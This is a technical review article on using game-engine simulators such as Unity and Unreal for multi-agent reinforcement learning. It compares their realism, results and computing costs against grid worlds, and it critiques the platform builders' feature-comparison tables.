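# Game-engine simulators for multi-agent reinforcement learning: what their realism adds, what it costs, and how results compare with grid worlds

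## Background: how agents are trained in simulators, from grid worlds to game engines

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in a shared environment, where each agent's outcome depends on what the others do. An agent is a program that receives observations, picks actions and collects a numerical reward. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is now almost always a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the rewards. This takes far more trial and error than is practical with real robots or vehicles, so researchers do nearly all of it in simulators.

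Simulators differ in how much of the world they model. The simplest are grid worlds, boards on which agents move from cell to cell in discrete turns. The most elaborate run inside game engines such as Unity and Unreal, which studios use to build video games. These engines supply rendering, physics, animation and editing tools, so agents can receive camera images, objects can fall and collide, and scenes can be built from ready-made parts. Engine simulators also need more computing power and setup work than grid worlds, and their results may or may not match those from grid worlds.

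### One task as a board and as a room

A grid world can represent two agents carrying an object together with a few simple rules. In *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agents leave a room one at a time, find an item and grasp it by standing in the cells to its left and right. The item then moves only when both agents choose the same direction. Each agent has five actions (stay, left, right, up, down), so only four of the 25 possible pairs of actions move the item. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) uses a 16 × 16 grid for the same task. The agents share a reward equally when the item reaches the drop zone, and they lose 0.05 for walking into an obstacle and 0.01 for standing still.

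Perception is trivial here. In the 2017 version, the network's input is a 16 × 16 array of numbers in which one agent always appears as 250, its partner as 200, the goods as 150 and an obstacle as 50. The agents have to learn the route and how to keep choosing the same direction at the same moment.

*A Cordial Sync* (Jain, Weihs and colleagues, 2020) introduces FurnMove, a similar task in three dimensions. Two agents start out holding a television and must carry it across a living room to a TV stand. The rooms come from AI2-THOR, a set of indoor scenes that run in Unity. Each agent receives an 84 × 84 colour picture from its own viewpoint and can exchange short messages with its partner. It has 13 actions for walking, turning, waiting, and moving or rotating the television. That makes 169 pairs of actions, of which only 16 (9.5%) are compatible at any given relative orientation of the two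 agents. Besides finding a route and agreeing on actions, the agents now have to learn from pixels where the free floor is, whether the television is about to hit a sofa, and where the partner is when something blocks the view.

The same group also made a grid-world copy of FurnMove, in which the agents receive a top-down map that labels the free cells, the television, the goal and the other agent. Their best decentralised method finished 58.7% of test episodes in the simulated rooms and 76.2% in the grid world. A simpler method, in which the agents exchange messages and then each choose an action independently, finished 32.8% and 69.4%. The first method did better in both versions, but its lead was 26 percentage points in the rooms and only 7 in the grid world.

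The reward also matters. In *GridToPix*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained FurnMove agents with a reward only for finishing, without the usual extra reward for progress towards the goal. Agents that learned directly from pictures succeeded in under 1% of episodes, against 56% for agents in a grid world. The group warns that the comparison is loose because the grid-world agents had different inputs and trained until they nearly stopped improving. They think the gap arises because agents with pictures must learn to see and plan at once, so the planning part of the network keeps adapting to a perception part that is still changing. When they first trained agents in the grid world and then had the picture-based agents imitate them, success rose to about 25%.

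Agents in FurnMove still move as if on a grid, in steps of exactly 0.25 metres and turns of 90 degrees, so its rooms add much more visual realism than mechanics. Other versions of the carrying task add the mechanics, which a grid world reduces to standing in the correct cell. In *Arena* (Song, Wojcicki and colleagues, 2020), a collection of multi-agent games built in Unity, two robot ants push a box, and each has to learn basic skills such as moving forward, for which the designers provide a separate reward. In *TeamHOI* (2026), simulated humanoids carry a table. They have to spread out over 64 possible contact points along the underside of its edge to keep it stable as they lift it, and the reward has separate parts for walking to the table, touching it, lifting, transporting and putting it down.

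### The Markov game

Researchers describe all of these tasks, board or room, with one mathematical object, the partially observable Markov game. The notation varies a little from author to author. A compact version, close to the one in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), is

$$\langle N, S, \{A_i\}, T, \{R_i\}, \{\Omega_i\}, \{O_i\}, \gamma \rangle .$$

$N$ is the set of agents. $S$ is the set of states, where a state holds everything the simulator must keep track of: the positions of both agents and the box, the walls, the time left. $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, and one action from each agent makes up a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after that joint action. The game is "Markov" because this probability depends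 on the present state and the joint action alone. $R_i(s, a)$ is agent $i$'s reward. $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O_i$ determines which one it gets. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of its face value. Each agent's policy $\pi_i$ should make its expected discounted reward as large as possible:

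$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_{i,t}\right].$$

The expectation depends on every agent's policy, and this is what separates the problem from ordinary reinforcement learning.

*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) divides games by their rewards. In cooperative games, all agents have the same reward function, as in the carrying task. In competitive games, the rewards sum to zero, and mixed games have elements of both. Most benchmarks in this field are cooperative or pit a cooperative team against scripted opponents.

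Partial observability makes even the cooperative case hard. An agent that sees only part of the state should usually base its choice on everything it has seen so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) gives a rough count of $|A_i|^{|\Omega_i|^{H}}$ deterministic policies per agent for a task of $H$ steps. With five actions ($|A_i| = 5$), two possible observations ($|\Omega_i| = 2$) and three steps, that is 390,625 policies for one agent and about 153 billion pairs for two. Learning algorithms sample this space rather than search it exhaustively, using experience generated by the simulator.

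### One environment step

An environment step is one round in which every agent observes and acts once. The simulator first computes an observation for each agent from the current state. These may be state observations, which are lists of numbers such as positions and health, or image observations, which the simulator must render as camera pictures. Each policy network then turns its observation, usually with some memory of earlier ones, into probabilities over actions, and the program samples one action per agent.

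Next the simulator applies the joint action. On a board this means checking a few cells and updating a few coordinates. In an engine it means simulating physics frame by frame until the next decision is due. *Unreal-MAP* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a platform for building MARL tasks in the Unreal engine, has a default gap between decisions of half a second of simulated time, or 15 physics frames per step at 30 frames per simulated second. In the group's own efficiency test, each step contained 1,280 frames. Frame and step counts for the same run can therefore differ by a factor of a thousand, so platform speeds reported in frames and in steps are not directly comparable.

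The simulator then returns rewards, and the training program stores the observations, actions and rewards. After collecting a batch of this experience over multiple steps, the program updates the networks to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. The loop then continues with the new policies. An episode is one run from the starting state to the end of the task.

### Why the agents need so much experience

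Juliani, Berges and colleagues (2018), in *Unity*, estimate that modern learning algorithms need up to billions of samples. In one of Hu and colleagues' test tasks, an episode lasts at most 100 steps and training takes 100,000 episodes, so a single run can use up to 10 million environment steps. The group compared seven algorithms on 15 tasks with at least five random seeds each, which makes at least 525 runs.

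MARL adds difficulties to those common to all reinforcement learning. One is non-stationarity, which *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) attributes to the agents learning simultaneously, so that each agent's surroundings keep changing from its point of view. Suppose one carrier has learned to go left around the table because its partner usually does. If the partner's policy then shifts to the right, the first carrier's experience is out of date even though the room has not changed. When agents share a reward, it is also unclear which of them earned it (the credit assignment problem).

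The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and ten have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$. Theorists call this the "curse of multi-agency", a term that appears in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026). The problem is worst when few joint actions are useful. In FurnMove, the share of joint actions that are compatible falls from 9.5% with two agents to 2.1% with three.

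The task becomes harder still when agents choose their actions independently. Suppose that going left together and going right together are equally good, and that each agent goes left half the time. They will clash in half of all steps, however well each has learned its own part. The better method in *A Cordial Sync* gives the agents a common stream of random numbers, which they use to pick one of several joint strategies before acting within it. On the three-agent board, the independent method never completed the task, while the method with common random numbers succeeded 57.8% of the time, close to its 58.7% with two agents and camera pictures. Adding a third carrier to the board therefore reduced this method's success about as much as replacing the board with a room, so realism is only one of several things that can make a task hard.

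The standard response is to relax the conditions during training. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the training program may use the full state and everyone's actions, but each finished policy runs on its own agent's observations alone. Li and colleagues found this arrangement dominant across the video games they reviewed. Two families of algorithm built on it recur throughout the literature on engine simulators:

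- Value decomposition, of which QMIX is the usual example, learns a value $Q_i$ for each agent's actions and mixes these into one team value $Q_{tot}$, with the constraint $\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i \geq 0$, so that each agent's own best action is also its part of the team's best joint action.
- Policy gradient methods, of which MAPPO is the usual example, adjust each agent's action probabilities directly, with the help of a central value function (the critic) that sees more than the agents do and drops out after training.

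Either family can use parameter sharing, in which all agents run one network that takes the agent's index as an extra input. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this setup for both QMIX and MAPPO. Because the agents share a network, every agent's experience trains the same weights.

### Four kinds of simulator

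Grid worlds are the simplest simulators. In Level-Based Foraging, each agent and food item has a level, and a group of agents can pick up an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Agents Lab's *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* describes versions with two or three agents on an 8 × 8 board, including some in which each agent sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. Another popular grid world is Overcooked, in which cooks share a cramped kitchen and have to pass ingredients and dishes without blocking each other.

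Particle and physics benchmarks have continuous movement but no full game engine. The Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE) is a flat world of moving discs. In its Spread task, three agents must cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. Each agent receives its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the other agents and the landmarks. Multi-Agent MuJoCo has much more detailed mechanics, simulated with the MuJoCo physics engine, which is common in robotics research. It divides the joints of a single robot among several agents, which must cooperate to make it walk.

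Other benchmarks use existing commercial or sports games. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) runs in StarCraft II, where each agent controls one soldier against an army run by the game's built-in AI and receives information only about units within a certain radius. Google Research Football uses an open-source football simulator. These games look detailed on screen, but SMAC agents receive feature vectors, not the images a human player sees. The games are also hard to adapt to other tasks. Hu and colleagues point out that no one can reconfigure a StarCraft scenario into a football match.

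General-purpose engines such as Unity, Unreal and the open-source Godot have no built-in subject. With a toolkit (ML-Agents for Unity, Unreal-MAP for Unreal), researchers can build whatever task they like, including a grid world, and ML-Agents ships with one. So an experiment that runs in Unity isn't necessarily realistic. AI2-THOR also runs in Unity but offers a fixed set of rooms, which makes it more like the ready-made games.

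Juliani and colleagues sort simulators by how much a researcher can change, into single environments, suites of environments, platforms for one domain, and general platforms. Hu and colleagues separate benchmarks with a physics engine from those without. They consider benchmarks without one good for testing the limits of algorithms, and benchmarks with one closer to practical use but more restrictive for researchers. This is a fair description of the older benchmarks, but it also supports the case for their own product, which is meant to combine both advantages.

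### Realism comes in separate parts

"Realistic" can mean at least four things. Visual fidelity is how closely the simulator's images match the real world, and physical fidelity is how closely its motion and contact do. Scenario scale is the number of agents and objects and the size of the map. Scene diversity is the number of different layouts, objects and tasks the agents meet.

A simulator can have any of these without the others. MuJoCo has high-quality physics but, as Juliani and colleagues note, limited rendering. DeepMind Lab, a 3D platform for first-person tasks, has textured corridors but primitive physics. MAgent supports very large groups of agents on a plain grid, without images or physics. FurnMove has near-photorealistic images and 30 living rooms, but only one kind of object to carry and one kind of destination.

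A task can be difficult without complex visuals or physics. Juliani and colleagues, who also count task logic and social interaction among agents as kinds of complexity, give the example of Go, which has almost no visual or physical complexity but is difficult because of the size of the search. A claim that engine tasks are "more challenging" may be based on their visuals, physics, number of agents or harder rules.

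Engine scenes are hard to compare with grid worlds because all four properties usually change at once, so a difference in results cannot be traced to any one of them. The two versions of FurnMove are easier to compare than most, since the actions and the goal stay the same and the main difference is what the agents perceive. But this comparison only provides evidence about sight, and the effect of realistic contact and weight remains untested.

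### From Minecraft to Unreal

The first widely used 3D platforms were built on existing games. Project Malmo and DeepMind Lab, both from 2016, run in Minecraft and on the engine of the shooter Quake III Arena, respectively. They ran fast on modern hardware, but their graphics and physics were dated. Agents Lab also found that the public release of DeepMind Lab did not support multi-agent play, even though DeepMind had published multi-agent work. Unity's developers released ML-Agents and argued that a modern engine could serve as a general platform for AI research (Juliani and colleagues, 2018). Song and colleagues then built the 35 games of Arena, choosing Unity over Malmo and DeepMind Lab for its rendering, physics, visual editor and large stock of existing assets. In *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (November 2020), Carter, Sanchez and colleagues explained that DeepMind also used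 Unity because DeepMind Lab was excellent for learning navigation but poor for learning how objects move and interact. Hu and colleagues released Unreal-MAP in 2025, choosing Unreal partly because its source code is fully open to modification. They acknowledge that their platform still runs physics and scene logic on the CPU and cannot train as fast as simulators that run entirely on a graphics processor.

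## What the engine platforms offer, and what their descriptions can show

Most of what is publicly known about engine platforms comes from the people who built them. Their papers explain why they use an engine and how the software works, and usually include a table comparing the platform with its rivals. The papers are generally reliable on design, but they are much weaker evidence that realism helps agents learn, and some of their comparisons are wrong.

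### The argument for a general engine

Juliani and colleagues, all of whom worked for Unity Technologies, made the fullest case. They start from the observation that benchmarks wear out. Learning algorithms had beaten human scores on the games of the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari titles that drove much of the field's early progress, so a new algorithm could no longer prove much there. Researchers therefore need a steady supply of harder environments, and the group names four ways in which an environment can be hard:

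- Sensory complexity comes from images, sound and other raw signals.
- Physical complexity comes from objects that respond to force and contact, and from bodies that are difficult to control.
- Task-logic complexity comes from search, planning and goals with several stages.
- Social complexity comes from other agents who communicate, cooperate or compete.

They also require the simulation to run fast and in many copies, and to let researchers change it during training, for example by making a task gradually harder or by varying textures and lighting so that a policy does not depend on them.

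The group sorts simulators into four classes by how many of these things a researcher can control. A single environment, such as one Atari game, is fixed. A suite is a package of fixed environments with similar observations and actions, and the group puts AI2-THOR here. On a domain-specific platform, researchers can write their own tasks, but only of one kind. VizDoom and DeepMind Lab allow only a first-person view, and Project Malmo allows only what the rules of Minecraft permit. MuJoCo compiles its models before a run, which makes it awkward to create and destroy objects during an episode. A general platform has no such restriction, so it can reproduce everything in the other three classes. The group's table lists one example, Unity with ML-Agents.

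The group is right that benchmarks wear out, and the Atari games are good evidence for it. The choice of the four kinds of complexity has less support. The group's main reason for including physical complexity is that human intelligence developed in the physical world. This is a motive for building such environments, but it doesn't show that agents learn anything better or more general in them. The group also concedes that it is sometimes unclear which properties make an environment a worthwhile benchmark.

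Obstacle Tower, their showpiece, is a Unity game with 100 randomly generated floors of puzzles, enemies and locked-off rooms. Agents trained with standard algorithms for 20 million steps climbed about five floors. People with five minutes of practice averaged 15 floors and experts 50, while the winner of a six-month public contest trained an agent that averaged 19.4. These results show that an engine task can be very hard, but they again don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the camera images, the changing layouts or the rare rewards. The game also has only one agent, so it can't test the complexity that comes from interacting with other agents.

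The complaint about narrower platforms is fair, since the restrictions are real. Ward and colleagues at DeepMind, who had no engine to sell, made much the same complaint when they explained their choice of Unity in *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence*. But they also point out that everything in Minecraft looks and behaves in a uniform way, which can make it easier for an agent to carry what it has learned from one task to the next. They gave up this advantage of a narrow platform for variety. Specialised simulators are also often better at their speciality. Unity's built-in physics options are Nvidia's PhysX and the Havok engine, but plug-ins can replace them with MuJoCo or Bullet, so part of Unity's generality comes from its ability to use specialised physics engines.

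The last premise, that a general engine can produce all four kinds of complexity, is hard to dispute in principle. Unity can render near-photorealistic pictures, depth maps and infrared views, and simulate rigid bodies, soft bodies and fluids. But an engine has no built-in observations, rewards or episodes. Juliani and colleagues accept that Unreal could also serve as a general platform, but say it lacks the research software that adds these. They also admit that Unity needs more memory than an Atari game and adds overhead when researchers run many copies.

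The group's description of ML-Agents version 1.0 contained little evidence on social complexity. Its example team games were toy football matches with three or four agents on the pitch. The toolkit included general-purpose learning algorithms, imitation learning and self-play (training an agent against copies of itself), but not value decomposition or a central critic, the two standard tools for training a cooperative team.

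### How ML-Agents connects Unity to a learning program

A Unity scene is a hierarchy of objects whose behaviour depends on the components a developer attaches to them. ML-Agents adds three elements. The Agent component lets an object observe, act and collect rewards. Sensors supply the agent's observations, which can be rendered images, arbitrary lists of numbers, or ray-casts (lines that the engine projects from the agent to detect what they hit). A single Academy counts the simulation steps and manages all the agents. It also holds settings, such as gravity or object size, that a researcher can change during training.

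Every agent has a policy with a behaviour name. Agents with the same name run the same policy and pool their experience, which amounts to parameter sharing. In the carrying task, a developer could give both carriers one name and a rival pair that tries to block them another. A policy can also be a hand-written script, a person with a keyboard, or a trained neural network that runs inside the game.

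The learning happens outside Unity, in a Python program that launches the Unity application and exchanges messages with it through gRPC, Google's system for letting one program call functions in another. In each environment step, Unity sends observations to Python, and Python sends back the chosen actions. A wrapper gives the Unity environment the standard interface of the Gym library, which requires only a function to reset the environment and a function to take a step. A researcher can then use a Unity scene in a training program written for a different environment.

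Because of this division, the developer's choice of sensors determines how much of the scene reaches the learner. With a camera, the network has to learn from pixels, but if it receives only a list of coordinates, lighting and textures don't affect training.

DeepMind's system uses the same engine and messaging method for a different purpose. ML-Agents makes it easy to turn an existing game into a learning environment and put the trained agents back into the game. Ward and colleagues wanted sealed environments that would behave identically for every researcher, so they packaged each one as a server that agents connect to. They describe an agent's body as an avatar with sensors and actuators. A separate object, the task, defines the rewards, when an episode starts and ends, and how time advances. This separation lets them combine tasks and scenes freely, and agents in one simulation can have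 different tasks.

They also had to change how Unity handles time. Games must run in real time, so Unity lengthens the interval between frames and simulates more coarsely when a scene is too heavy for the computer. An experiment could therefore turn out differently on a slower machine. DeepMind's version fixes the interval and lets one decision cover as many frames as the task needs. In an environment called Construction, for example, the agent places a block, and the simulation then runs until a ball has rolled over the blocks and come to rest.

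### How Unreal-MAP separates tasks from maps

Unreal-MAP has five layers, each building on the one below. Hu and colleagues expect most users to work only in the top two.

| Layer (bottom to top) | Written in | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Native | Unreal Engine, with modifications | Physics, rendering, 3D assets |
| Specification | C++ | Clock, start and end of episodes, communication |
| Base classes | Blueprints (Unreal's visual scripting language) | Agents, passive objects, a bridge to Python |
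| Advanced modules | Blueprints | Appearance, perception, movement, maps, complex objects |
| Interface | Python | Observations, rewards, choice of map, agents and teams |

The modifications at the bottom were necessary because the engine's own tools did not suit large numbers of agents. In a game, a few computer-controlled characters need to detect the player. With 200 agents, every agent may need to detect every other, which requires a 200 × 200 table of who can perceive whom. Unreal's detection system was too slow for this, so the group rewrote it to compute distances in batches.

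On top of these layers, the group separates several concepts that ready-made benchmarks usually combine. Agents make decisions, while entities, such as street lamps or moving obstacles, do not. A team is a set of agents with a common goal, and each team can run its own algorithm. A task fixes the types and numbers of agents, their teams, and what they can observe and do. A scenario is a template from which users can derive many related tasks. A map is only the place where a task happens, such as a small room or a city. Rewards depend mostly on events. The simulator records when an agent dies or an episode ends, and a Python function converts the record into a number.

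A user can therefore move a task to a new map and reuse its rules, rewards and training set-up, provided that the agents physically fit and a function can find valid starting positions for them. The agents may still face a different problem on the new map. Walls may block their view, since one of Unreal-MAP's modules can hide whatever is behind a wall, and a narrow street can change which formation works best. A policy trained on one map may also not work on another. Hu and colleagues vary the properties of individual agents, their types, their number and the number of teams across their experimental tasks, but they do not report what happens when only the map changes.

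A companion program called HMAP connects the tasks to the learning algorithms. In one of the group's example configurations, three teams compete in a single world, one training with QMIX and the other two with MAPPO. HMAP also works with SMAC and MPE, so a researcher can run the same algorithm code on an engine task and on an older benchmark. Like DeepMind, the group took control of the engine's clock. With the same random seed, agents should follow the same paths at any simulation speed and on any hardware.

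### Four scenarios and 15 tasks

Hu and colleagues built four scenarios to show the range of the platform, and derived 15 tasks from them.

| Scenario | Learning team | Opponents | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal Clash | 8 to 100 cars and drones | 10 to 100 cars and drones | 6 |
| Monster Crisis | 8 mushroom-shaped agents | 1 monster with 400, 600 or 800 health | 3 |
| Flag Capture | 10 or 15 robots | 1 or 2 teams of 15 robots | 3 |
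| Navigation Game | 3 to 5 ground and air navigators | 2 ground keepers | 3 |

Metal Clash is a SMAC-style battle with three types of unit. Missile cars are slow but can hit ground or air targets 1,000 distance units away. Laser cars are faster, have half the range and can hit only ground targets. Support drones are the fastest, have the least health and can repair the cars. In the largest task, the learning team has 40 laser cars, 40 missile cars and 20 drones and faces an identical force, for a total of 200 units. The team earns 0.1 for each enemy it destroys and loses 0.05 for each of its own units destroyed. At the end, the side with more total health gets 1 and the other loses 1. Both sides lose 1 for a draw, so they have no incentive to avoid fighting.

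The other scenarios each isolate a different difficulty. In Monster Crisis, the team receives a reward only if it kills the monster. At the highest difficulty, the agents have to form up outside the monster's range and attack almost simultaneously, and nothing indicates that this strategy works until they first succeed by chance. In Flag Capture, robots can't destroy each other. They pick up a flag and shield its carrier, and the team that has held the flag longest wins. With three teams, seizing the flag first can be a mistake, because both rivals then converge on the carrier. In the Navigation Game, a flying agent has to hover over one of two landmarks for ten seconds. Ground keepers can chase it off, but friendly ground agents can chase the keepers away.

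These tasks cover a wide range of team structures, but they may not need a game engine. Mixed unit types, rare rewards and three-sided contests are all properties of the rules, and a much simpler simulator could include them. Hu and colleagues state that they intend the tasks only to show that users can build such tasks and train existing algorithms on them, not as benchmarks. A score on Metal Clash is therefore not comparable to one on SMAC, where many groups have trained on the same fixed scenarios.

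### Bigger and more varied worlds

Unreal-MAP provides tools for building environments and a few examples. *UnrealZoo* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead offers about 100 finished scenes, which professional artists made and sold on Unreal's online marketplace, and adds controllable characters and a Python interface. The scenes include supermarkets, train stations, temples, factories, villages and mountains. The paper classifies 35 as landscapes, 28 as communities of several buildings, 23 as single buildings with their surroundings and 15 as indoor spaces. The largest, a medieval countryside, covers more than 16 square kilometres.

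Researchers can control humans, animals, cars, motorbikes, drones, mobile robots and free-flying cameras. Excluding the cameras, there are 67 models, including 27 animals, 19 humans and 14 four-legged robots. Each carries a camera that can return colour pictures, depth maps or segmentation masks, which label the pixels of each object. The bodies also have a built-in navigation system that finds paths across walkable ground. In the city scenes, pedestrians keep to the pavement and cars to the road.

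The bodies in UnrealZoo move and interact through animation, and the physics engine does not compute the forces involved. When an agent opens a door, the door switches from closed to open without a hand turning the handle. Crouching, jumping and climbing replay stored movements. Zhong and colleagues think this suits research on high-level reasoning and planning, because researchers don't have to solve motor control first. They list limited physical fidelity and basic interaction between agents among the platform's weaknesses. In their experiments, they train one agent at a time to find an object or follow a person, and the other people in the scene are distractors that wander at random. UnrealZoo supports many agents, but Zhong and colleagues have not yet shown a group of agents learning together in it.

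*SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator built on Unreal Engine 5 that generates cities automatically, with the aim of unlimited variety. It first generates a road network, then places buildings along the roads and rejects any that overlap. Finally, it adds trees, benches and parked cars, with looser collision checks to save computing time. The simulator also models traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, and includes more than 100 handmade scenes.

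SimWorld's agents are language models that give instructions in ordinary English, such as "sit on the nearest chair". A planner translates each instruction into a path and a series of basic movements. In the main experiment, 20 agents run by the same language model work as couriers in a generated city for 5,000 steps. They bid for delivery orders, can share them, and can spend their earnings on a scooter. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already trained and did not learn from rewards in the simulator. The experiment therefore tests decision-making by existing models and is not itself MARL, though others could use the same world for it.

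### Comparison tables

All four groups include a table comparing their own platform with its competitors. In the table that Hu and colleagues published with the 2026 conference version of their paper, Unreal-MAP has a tick in all ten columns, and none of the 16 other entries has more than five.

The table's "3D Physics Engine" column wrongly has a dash for Unity ML-Agents. Unity simulates three-dimensional physics with PhysX or Havok, and several of the ML-Agents example tasks consist of keeping a jointed body on its feet. The column is also inconsistent, since Marathon, a set of running and backflipping tasks built in Unity, has a tick. SMAC has one too. URLT, an earlier research toolkit for Unreal, has a dash although it runs on the same engine as Unreal-MAP. GodotRL, a toolkit for the Godot engine, also has a dash, although Godot simulates physics in three dimensions. In the longer 2025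 version of the paper, the group states that any environment built on a game engine counts as having a physics engine, so all three toolkits should have a tick.

Perhaps the dashes mean that the other toolkits' physics is not good enough. The text says that ML-Agents has problems with simulation fidelity, and cites a review of physics engines, but the column is about whether a toolkit has an engine, not how good the engine is. The dashes could also mean that a toolkit only passes on its engine's physics and has none of its own, but then Unreal-MAP should lose its tick as well. Whatever the reason, the table makes Unreal-MAP appear to be the only general platform with 3D physics.

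Other entries are debatable. ML-Agents has a dash for multi-team support, although a developer can put any number of separately trained groups into one scene by giving them different behaviour names. At least one claim improved between versions. In 2025 the group wrote that no other platform could control simulation speed the way theirs does, but in the 2026 table ML-Agents has a tick for controllable speed.

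Other comparisons have the same kind of problem. Zhong and colleagues' table has no tick for multiple agents beside AI2-THOR, yet the two agents in FurnMove carry a television through AI2-THOR rooms. Ren and colleagues grade simulators by their fidelity to real-world mechanics and give UnrealZoo and SimWorld the highest mark, but the UnrealZoo paper says that its physical fidelity is limited and that its interactions are animations. Juliani and colleagues' table, which puts only Unity in the top class, has no obvious error, but they both defined that class and chose what to put in it.

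I don't think any of this needs bad faith to explain it.

Authors know their own platform far better than the others, and they choose comparison-table columns for the features they worked on. None of the ten columns in the Unreal-MAP table records whether the example tasks give agents camera images, where ML-Agents would have the advantage. Such tables are useful for finding which platforms exist and which engine each one uses, but their entries about competing platforms are of little use until someone checks them against those platforms' own documentation.

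### What reaches the learner

Even an accurate feature table would list only what someone could build with a platform, not what the agents perceived during training. In the groups' own experiments, what the agents perceived often differed greatly from what the platform made possible.

| Platform | What it can render | What agents received in the group's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Agents | Near-photorealistic images, depth, infrared | Lists of numbers in some tasks, 84 × 84 colour pictures in others |
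| Unreal-MAP | Unreal's full graphics | Lists of numbers |
| UnrealZoo | Photorealistic images, depth, masks | Segmentation masks for the reinforcement-learning agents, colour pictures for GPT-4o |
| SimWorld | Photorealistic images, depth, masks | No camera pictures in the delivery task, because rendering was off |

Unreal-MAP is the clearest example of agents receiving numbers instead of images. In Metal Clash, a missile car observes itself, up to eight allies and up to eight enemies, with 20 numbers for each, so its network receives a list of 340 numbers. If fewer units are in range, zeros fill the gaps. Agents in the other three scenarios also get facts such as positions, health and speed. The engine sends this information to Python, where a function assembles each agent's list without using images. Users can turn rendering off during training to save computing power. The tick for "Render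 During Training" in the 2026 table means that a person can watch a run live, even from another computer.

In Monster Crisis, the village's appearance therefore matters only to human viewers. Replacing the buildings with grey blocks of the same shape would not change the agents' observations. By contrast, the example grid world in ML-Agents, which runs in Unity, gives the agent an 84 × 84 colour picture, so its visual input is harder to learn from than that of a battle between 200 vehicles in Unreal.

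UnrealZoo falls in between. Its reinforcement-learning agents learn from a first-person view, so they have to cope with perspective and with objects that hide one another. They also benefit from the artists' layouts, but they see the scenes through a segmentation mask, which removes the lighting, textures and weather that account for most of the photorealism.

Physics needs to be assessed separately from graphics, because it can affect agents that receive no images. Unreal-MAP computes collisions and movement in every frame, so a wall stops a car, and the car's next numerical observation reflects that. But the learner only chooses among a few commands, such as moving in one of four directions or attacking a type of target, and the engine computes the motion. In the Walker task of ML-Agents, the learner has to deal with the physics directly, controlling a humanoid body with 26 degrees of freedom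 and keeping it from falling. However, that task has no other agents to cooperate with.

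## Speed tests without camera images

When agents receive lists of numbers instead of images, the simulator can skip rendering, but it still has to simulate the world, exchange messages with the learning program and wait for the policy networks. Published throughput without rendering ranges from 27 environment steps per second, for one copy of a large StarCraft battle, to 67 million, for 10,000 copies of a simple communication puzzle. The simulators differ greatly, and so does what each group counted. Kaup, Wolff and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research*, note that quantitative speed comparisons are rare and often come from the engines' own developers.

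### What one environment step costs

With $n$ agents, one step takes roughly

$$T_{step} = F\,c_{frame}(n) + c_{see}\,n^2 + c_{msg}(n) + c_{net}(n).$$

$F$ is the number of physics frames per step, and $c_{frame}$ is the time the simulator takes to move every body and check for collisions in one frame. $c_{see}$ is the time it takes to check whether one agent can perceive another. $c_{msg}$ is the time spent on messages between the simulator and the Python program, and $c_{net}$ is the time spent on the policy networks.

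In a grid world, $F$ is 1 and a frame consists of a few array look-ups, so passing messages and running the networks can easily take longer than simulating the world. In an engine, $F$ is the simulated time between decisions divided by the simulated time per frame. Hu and colleagues used half a second and 1/2,560 of a second in their experiments, which gives 1,280 frames per step. At 30 frames per simulated second, a step would have only 15 frames, so their shorter frame time multiplies the physics work by about 85.

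The group found three bottlenecks when it scaled Unreal up to large teams. One was the table of which agents can perceive which others. This table is the $n^2$ term in the formula, and it grows from 400 entries with 20 agents to 40,000 with 200. Each agent may also have its own sight range and field of view, such as a cone or a sphere. The group computes distances in batches and now runs these checks in parallel.

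Hu and colleagues also found that passing messages between Unreal and Python took negligible time for small teams but significant time above 100 agents, because the data packets become so large. They now compress the packets and pass them through memory that both programs can read. The networks' input grows more slowly than the perception work, because each vehicle in the Metal Clash battles observes a limited number of neighbours. A team of 5 laser cars and 5 missile cars needs 2,800 numbers per step, and the team of 100 needs about 32,000, or about eleven times the input for ten times the agents.

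The formula doesn't include the remaining bottleneck, memory leaks. Unreal did not release all the memory of destroyed objects, so performance degraded during a run. A speed test of a few minutes could miss this. The group fixed the problem by recycling objects more carefully within each episode.

Hu and colleagues do not report how much time each of these fixes saved, so it is hard to tell which term is largest at a given team size. The learning algorithm can also be the bottleneck. With 100 learning agents, HATRPO, a policy gradient method with computationally heavy updates, froze on their server and produced no results.

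### Time dilation and parallel copies

One of Unreal-MAP's two speed controls is the time dilation factor, the ratio of simulated to real time. At a factor of 32, the engine simulates 32 seconds in each real second if the hardware can keep up, and otherwise runs as fast as it can. The simulated clock stops while the policies choose their actions, so a slow policy lengthens the run but does not make the agents react late.

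The other control is the number of parallel processes, each of which is a separate copy of the simulated world.

Hu and colleagues tested both the dilation factor and the number of processes on a server with an AMD 7742 processor and Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards. The task was a battle between two teams of 10 vehicles, with QMIX as the learning algorithm. Raising the dilation factor increased throughput and processor use roughly in proportion, until the processor's clock speed became the limit, and it barely changed memory use. Adding processes also increased throughput, but it used more of every resource, including graphics memory. When memory is short, it therefore makes sense to raise the dilation factor first. Once a single process can't run any faster, the only way to use idle processor cores is to add more processes.

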